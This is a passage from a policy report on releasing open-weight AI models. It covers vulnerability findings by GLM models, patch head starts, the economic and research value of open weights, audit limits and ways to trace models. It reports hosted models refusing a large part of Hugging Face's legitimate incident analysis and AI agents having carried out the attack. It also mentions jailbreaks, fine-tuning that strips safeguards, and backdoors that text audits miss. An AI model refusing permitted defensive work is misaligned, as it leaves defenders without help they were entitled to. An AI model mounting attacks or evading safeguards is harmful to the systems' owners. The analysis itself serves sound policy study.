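Z.ai said at the launch that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 in 269 open-source projects on 18 August, including 1,097 of high or critical severity. Only 53 had been made public. The rest were under embargo, so outsiders couldn't confirm them, though some maintainers may have known about them privately. One security company had submitted 56% of the findings, and several university laboratories had contributed others, so the total reflects the work of a large team of specialists as well as the models. Z.ai also offered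 to scan maintainers' code for them, which may be more useful to small projects than the weights.

The licence for GLM-5.3 allows almost any use, except that a company selling access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition. The review might lead a few of the largest cloud companies to monitor misuse, but it does not cover smaller hosts or anyone who runs the model privately.

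### The Hugging Face investigation

While investigating the July break-in, Hugging Face's team asked hosted models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work.

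Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, finishing in hours what would usually take days. During this work, the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, confirmed that the work was under way when its team contacted Hugging Face.

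David Sacks used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Hugging Face itself said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

The Hugging Face case shows that a hosted model's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be used instead. A single case can't show how often this happens, or how much longer the investigation would have taken without the open-weight model. Vetted access to a hosted model might also have worked if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Anthropic already had a programme that lifts certain safeguards for verified security professionals, and OpenAI had made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive in June. With either, Hugging Face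 would still have had to send sensitive data to another company.

The case is also weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models than for keeping existing ones available. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the work in this case, and it was about as good at cyber tasks as a hosted model from February, according to CAISI (2026).

### What a five-month head start is worth

Suppose defenders find a serious flaw in widely used software five months before attackers get an equally capable model. (UK AISI puts the lag for recent open-weight models at four to seven months.) Suppose also that a fix is ready at once and that half of the remaining exposed systems install it every h months. After t months, the share still exposed is 0.5^(t/h). Apart from UK AISI's estimate, the numbers in this example are invented.

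| Systems | Share of all systems | h | Still exposed after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and browsers that update automatically | 40% | 0.5 months | 0.1% |
| Company servers | 40% | 2.5 months | 25% |
| Industrial and connected devices | 20% | 20 months | 84% |

The total share still exposed when the attackers arrive is

0.4 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.84 ≈ 27%.

Without the five-month head start, all the systems would have been exposed on that day, so the head start removed 73% of the exposure. The benefit looks smaller over a longer period because the slowest systems stay exposed for years. The head start would cut the average time a system is open to attack from about 7.5 months to 5.2 months, a reduction of only 30%.

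Changing the assumptions shows where effort would help most.

| Change | Still exposed when attackers arrive |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| The head start lasts eleven days, as with GLM-5.3 | 80% |
| Confirming the flaw and writing the fix take two months | 36% |
| The head start lasts ten months | 17% |
| Companies install fixes twice as fast | 19% |

Speeding up company updates reduces exposure nearly as much as doubling the head start, without requiring the developer to withhold anything for longer. Finding the flaws that attackers will find matters even more. If defenders find only 60% of them, the average exposure is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27 ≈ 56%, because the other 40% stay fully exposed.

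In biology, the same head start would achieve much less. If it took three years to protect half of a population, about 91% would still be exposed after five months.

### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, treats this kind of preparation as a policy in its own right. It argues that controlling who has a capability gets harder as more developers become able to build it, so governments should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread. They can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or recover from it. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. She argued that using this time well was more realistic than trying to stop the capability from spreading.

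A buffer gives defenders a head start only once they have access to the capability or to fixes made with it. Glasswing's first partners had about 20 weeks between its announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. The organisations that joined in June had at most 12 weeks, and everyone else had to wait for patches.

There are several serious objections to relying on buffers:

- Nobody knows how long one will last. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Twelve weeks later, anyone could download a model that came close to it on one exploit-building benchmark.
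- Whoever controls the model decides who gets to prepare, which was Z.ai's objection to restricted access in Baptista and Chen's report. Patches from large companies protect small firms that use the same software, but not the software those firms write themselves.
- Repairs can help attackers. A patch shows them where the flaw was, so a burst of patches is dangerous for anyone who installs them slowly.
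- People may not prepare for a threat they can't see. Anthropic claims that Glasswing prompted many other organisations to check their own code with publicly available models, which suggests that an announcement can sometimes be enough.

These objections are good reasons to pay for repairs during a buffer and to announce its planned length. The buffer still has some value despite them, at least for software. For biology, a buffer of a few months would help only if governments had already spent years preparing.

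### The data that would settle it for software

Better data could settle much of this dispute for software. The most useful data would show, for each serious flaw, when someone found it, when the maintainers received the report, when they released a fix, and when half and then 90% of users had installed it. Anthropic's dashboard covers part of this, but it combines flaws reported last week with flaws reported in May. It would be more informative to publish the share of flaws reported in a given month that were repaired within 30, 90 and 180 days.

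Researchers also need to know whether attackers would find the same flaws as defenders. They could give GLM-5.3 the versions of software that Glasswing partners scanned in April, without access to later patches, and compare its findings with the partners' lists. If it found 200 real flaws and 120 were already on the lists, the partners' head start would have let them find about 60% of the flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could find.

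The effect of access itself is harder to measure, because organisations that join a programme like Glasswing probably have better security to begin with. Anthropic could deal with this by admitting the next group of eligible applicants in random order. After five months, outside testers would count the exploitable flaws left in the systems of those admitted early and those still waiting. Z.ai could do the same with its offer to scan open-source projects.

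To measure what defenders gain specifically from open weights, maintainers could also record which model found each flaw and whether the finder could have used a hosted one. Security teams could record each time a hosted model refused to help during an attack, and how long they took to find an alternative. Investigators would need to keep similar records of the models attackers used. If defenders without vetted access prevented more harm with an open-weight model than attackers caused with it, publishing that model would have favoured defence. If most repairs came from organisations that already had vetted access, a developer could delay publication with little loss of protection, provided the repairs reached users before the weights were published.

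## What open release is worth, and whether limited access can replace it

Defenders are only some of the people who gain from published weights. Businesses want cheaper models, hospitals want to keep patient records on their own machines, and researchers want to study how a model works inside. Before publishing a model, a developer should ask how much of these benefits people would lose if it only hosted the model, since they could still use the hosted service and existing open-weight models. This applies the marginal test to benefits, and it often gives a smaller estimate than counting everything people do with open models.

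### Downloads, use and value

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, but old models still had implausibly high totals because automated software keeps fetching them. One popular program for running models downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its routine tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. For some analyses, the researchers therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

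Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to many customers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at 942 million by March 2026, nearly half the total for the language models it tracks. But on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi handled 58% of the tokens counted for leading open-weight models in January. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so a rule that restricted only the most capable models would not affect most downloads.

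Tokens are a better measure of use, but OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Longpre and colleagues distrust its figures because its users and its selection of models are limited, while Lambert and Brand find that the figures show much the same trends as downloads. Neither OpenRouter's figures nor download counts can show how much a hospital uses a model on its own server. Use also differs from value, because someone who would have been just as happy with a hosted model at the same price gains nothing from a release, however many tokens they use.

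### Lower cost

The most direct attempt at a marginal test comes from Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. On OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86. Nagle and Yue asked what users of open models would pay if those models did not exist and they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%. Applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion for 2025, that gives a saving of between

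0.010 × $35.1 billion ≈ $0.35 billion and 0.035 × $35.1 billion ≈ $1.23 billion a year.

The saving is small partly because the developers of closed models also sell cheap models. It is probably larger now. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. The calculation assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competitors, and it leaves out fine-tuned models and anything people run privately.

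The same paper contains a much bigger number, $24.8 billion a year. This is what users of closed models could save by switching to open ones that are both cheaper and better on benchmarks. It should not count as a benefit of the next release, because those open models were already available and people had chosen not to switch. Some had good reasons. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports Nagle's view that rebuilding a system around a new model can be expensive, and the estimate does not deduct that expense. (Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights.)

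Tests on specific tasks show that open models can save a lot of money. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrote computer-checked proofs for two units of work for $4.24, compared with an estimated $26.68 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On a security benchmark in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 0.010 above the best closed model, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.055, so the test could not show which was better. But token prices are only part of the cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that people who run a model themselves pay for computing, engineering and checking instead, and that a cheap model may cost more overall if it raises more false alarms.

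The older open-weight model, GLM-5.2, is an important baseline here too. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2. People whose needs GLM-5.2 already met saved nothing when K3 came out, so the release mainly helped those who needed a more capable open-weight model.

### Competition

Any company with the hardware can host a published model. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same ability.

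It is less clear whether open releases also force down the prices of closed models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) claims that each major release leads closed competitors to cut their prices. But AI prices have been falling for other reasons too, so some of those cuts might have happened anyway. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably restrain closed prices but could not rule out other explanations. A better test would be whether closed models that compete closely with a new open release become cheaper while closed models that do different work do not.

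Investors seem to have expected Moonshot's Kimi K3 to hurt other Chinese developers most. When Moonshot announced the model, shares in Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, fell 35%, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Taboga warns that other news also affected the markets on those days.

K3 would have created some of this competition even if Moonshot had only hosted it. Publishing the weights also lets other companies host the model, which is useful because Moonshot ran short of capacity within days and paused new subscriptions. But Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing and specialised chips.

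### Privacy and local control

Nobody has a good estimate of how much an organisation gains by keeping its data in-house and its model unchanged. Özcan and colleagues use studies of open-source software instead. One study projects that such software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. The comparison is weak for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because few organisations can run them, whereas almost anyone can run ordinary software.

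Only people who run the weights themselves get the full benefit of open release, because anyone who uses an open-weight model through a host still sends data to another company. Some organisations also need a supplier they can hold to a contract. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies often require documented data handling and someone to take legal responsibility, which a downloaded file does not provide.

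The marginal benefit of an open release can be small even for a hospital that cannot send its records outside, to which having some open-weight model might be essential. In a test of cancer-treatment decisions in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 0.325, so keeping the data in-house would mean using a model that scored about 13% lower. The earlier GLM-5 scored 0.322, so the release of GLM-5.1 improved the hospital's score by about 1%.

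A developer could estimate this benefit by finding organisations that cannot use a hosted model and testing how much better the new model performs on their tasks than the best open-weight model they have. It could also provide part of the benefit by guaranteeing to host each version for a fixed period, such as five years, although users would have to trust it to do so.

### What researchers can do with each kind of access

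Safety researchers have a special claim to access because they may find the flaws that make a release dangerous. The studies covered so far needed very different kinds of access.

| Access | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending requests and reading the answers | CAISI's test of refusals with public jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning service | Training the model on chosen examples and checking whether it still refuses | Several studies of how fine-tuning undoes safeguards |
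| Internal activations | Reading or changing the model's internal activity as it runs | Anthropic's classifier that screens this activity |
| Full weights | Making any modification and repeating any test | *TamperBench*'s tampering with 21 models |
| Training data, code and computing | Training new models to see how the data affects them | The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues |

Casper and colleagues point out that researchers used fine-tuning services, which don't require published weights, for some of the work showing how easily people can tamper with models. They also credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available.

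The weights alone were not enough for the filtering experiments. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about research that needs data, documentation or copies of a model saved during training. Developers are sharing less of this material. Models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. For research on filtering, the complete training data of a small model could be more useful than the weights of a very large one.

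Researchers may also be unable to afford the hardware needed to make full use of the weights. Solaiman and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. That would require 41 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $1 million at $25,000 a chip. Most tampering and filtering studies have used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. A university that wanted to repeat them on Kimi K3 might be able to do more with a good fine-tuning service than with downloaded weights.

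### What an audit through text can miss

An auditor with text access can prove that a safeguard fails by getting around it once, but proving that it works is much harder. If an auditor sends 10,000 typical requests and gets no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at the 95% confidence level). On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 harmful answers a day. Random requests would also almost certainly miss a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a particular signal.

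The auditor also may not know whether the answers come from the model alone or have been filtered. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a chat page can hide filters around the model, which distort people's impression of what the model itself can do. An audit of a hosted model with its filters on can still show the public how the service behaves, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the developer published the weights.

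A text audit also can't distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has learned to refuse requests for it. Casper and colleagues add that a little more training or longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. Before a developer publishes a model, an auditor therefore needs at least fine-tuning access, and preferably the full weights.

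### Substitutes for publishing the weights

**A research interface** lets approved researchers run experiments on a model remotely. They might ask to record the activity in one layer or train the model on certain examples, and the developer's computers return the results. The developer has to pay for the computing and staff. It also has to decide how much detail is safe to return, and nobody has settled where that limit should be. Attackers can use an API to steal information about a model, and data on its internal activity could help them. The developer can also see every experiment, which may discourage researchers who are looking for something that would embarrass it.

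**Secure on-site access** gives researchers the full weights on a computer that the developer controls, and staff check anything the researchers take away. This requires travel, supervision and a lot of staff time, so it suits a few important audits better than hundreds of student projects. The main unsolved problem is that researchers depend on the developer, which can refuse access to its critics. Even a government body can lose access, as UK AISI reportedly did with two companies' newest models in September 2026. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period and the right to publish would help.

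**Split deployment** puts part of the model on the user's machine and keeps the rest on the developer's servers. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the output. Kimi K3 produces about 33 tokens a second on Moonshot's service, or one every 30 milliseconds. If each exchange added 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take 80 seconds instead of 30. A user could also try to reconstruct the hidden part from the data it sends back. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can do this easily when the hidden part is small, but nobody has a good understanding of how the difficulty grows with model size or the share kept private.

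**Hardware locking** ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. A hospital could then run the model on its own premises but not copy it elsewhere. The specialised hardware would be a serious expense for smaller organisations. It is also unclear how to build and maintain such a system when models and chips change so often.

**Encrypted deployment** uses homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes an encrypted model but keeps the only means of encrypting inputs for it, so users must send every request through the developer. This still takes far too much computation for a model as large as Kimi K3.

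These arrangements preserve different benefits.

| Form of access | Data can stay with the user | User can keep one version | Researchers can study the internals | Users can modify it freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | No | Only while the developer offers it | No | No |
| Research interface | No | Only while the developer offers it | Yes, within set limits | No |
| On-site access | No | Only while the developer allows it | Yes, for a few people | Only on site |
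| Split deployment | Partly | No | Only the part they hold | Only the part they hold |
| Hardware locking | Yes | Yes, unless the developer can revoke it | Depends on the lock | Depends on the lock |
| Encrypted deployment | No | No | No | No |
| Older open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The older open-weight model does best on every measure in the table, but it lacks the newest abilities. A developer that thinks its best model is too dangerous to publish could therefore host that model, open a research interface to it, and publish a weaker one. This would leave out researchers who need to modify the best model in ways the interface doesn't allow, and private users whose work the weaker model can't do.

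Some research could become easier without new technology. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some hinder them with legal or technical obstacles.

### How people trace open models

Researchers have three main ways of following the spread of a published model.

**Watermarks** are hidden marks that identify a model. Some methods add a signal as the model generates text, but anyone running the model can switch them off. Others train an unusual behaviour into the model or add a faint pattern to its weights. Ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or compressing the model, can make current watermarks undetectable, and distillation can defeat even the more durable ones.

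**Ancestry inference** compares two models' weights to test whether they were trained independently. This is possible because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. Checking one pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole site would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work less well on merged models, distilled models, and models whose origin someone has deliberately hidden. False matches would be a problem on large sites. Hugging Face has more than 2 million models, so if a test wrongly matched one unrelated model in 10,000, a search for copies of a single harmful model would produce about 200 false matches.

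**Platform records** are simpler, and researchers have learned more from them. People who upload an altered model to Hugging Face can name the one they started from. Using these labels, Lambert and Brand found that Qwen models were the basis for 69% of new adaptations in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress models or adapt them for particular uses. One community that repackages models accounted for 16.4% of recent downloads. This is good evidence that people use their freedom to modify models and that others benefit from the results. But uploaders can omit the label, and it doesn't show how anyone uses the model.

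A related technique would let a developer prove how it trained a model, for example that it left out certain biology papers. A regulator could then check a claim about filtering without seeing the data. The cryptographic proofs currently take far too much computing for a large training run.

### Abuse imagery from open image models

The best-documented serious harm from open weights is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and others.

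Developers have released image and video models with little public information about how they tried to prevent deepfakes. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for several models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Only two of the reports mentioned removing harmful material from the training data. The other developers may have removed such material without reporting it.

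Download sites can remove models altered for abuse but struggle to find them all. Ancestry inference could help by flagging a banned model that someone has uploaded again under a new name, as long as a person checked each match. It would not find copies that people share privately.

The test for releasing a new image model should be the same as for any other release, and should include whether the model makes abuse easier or more realistic than existing models do. Older models remain popular. Two listings of Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, made up 3.5% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. Download records can't be used to tell artists from abusers, so estimates of the harm have to come from police, charities and victims, and estimates of the benefit from people who use the models in their work.
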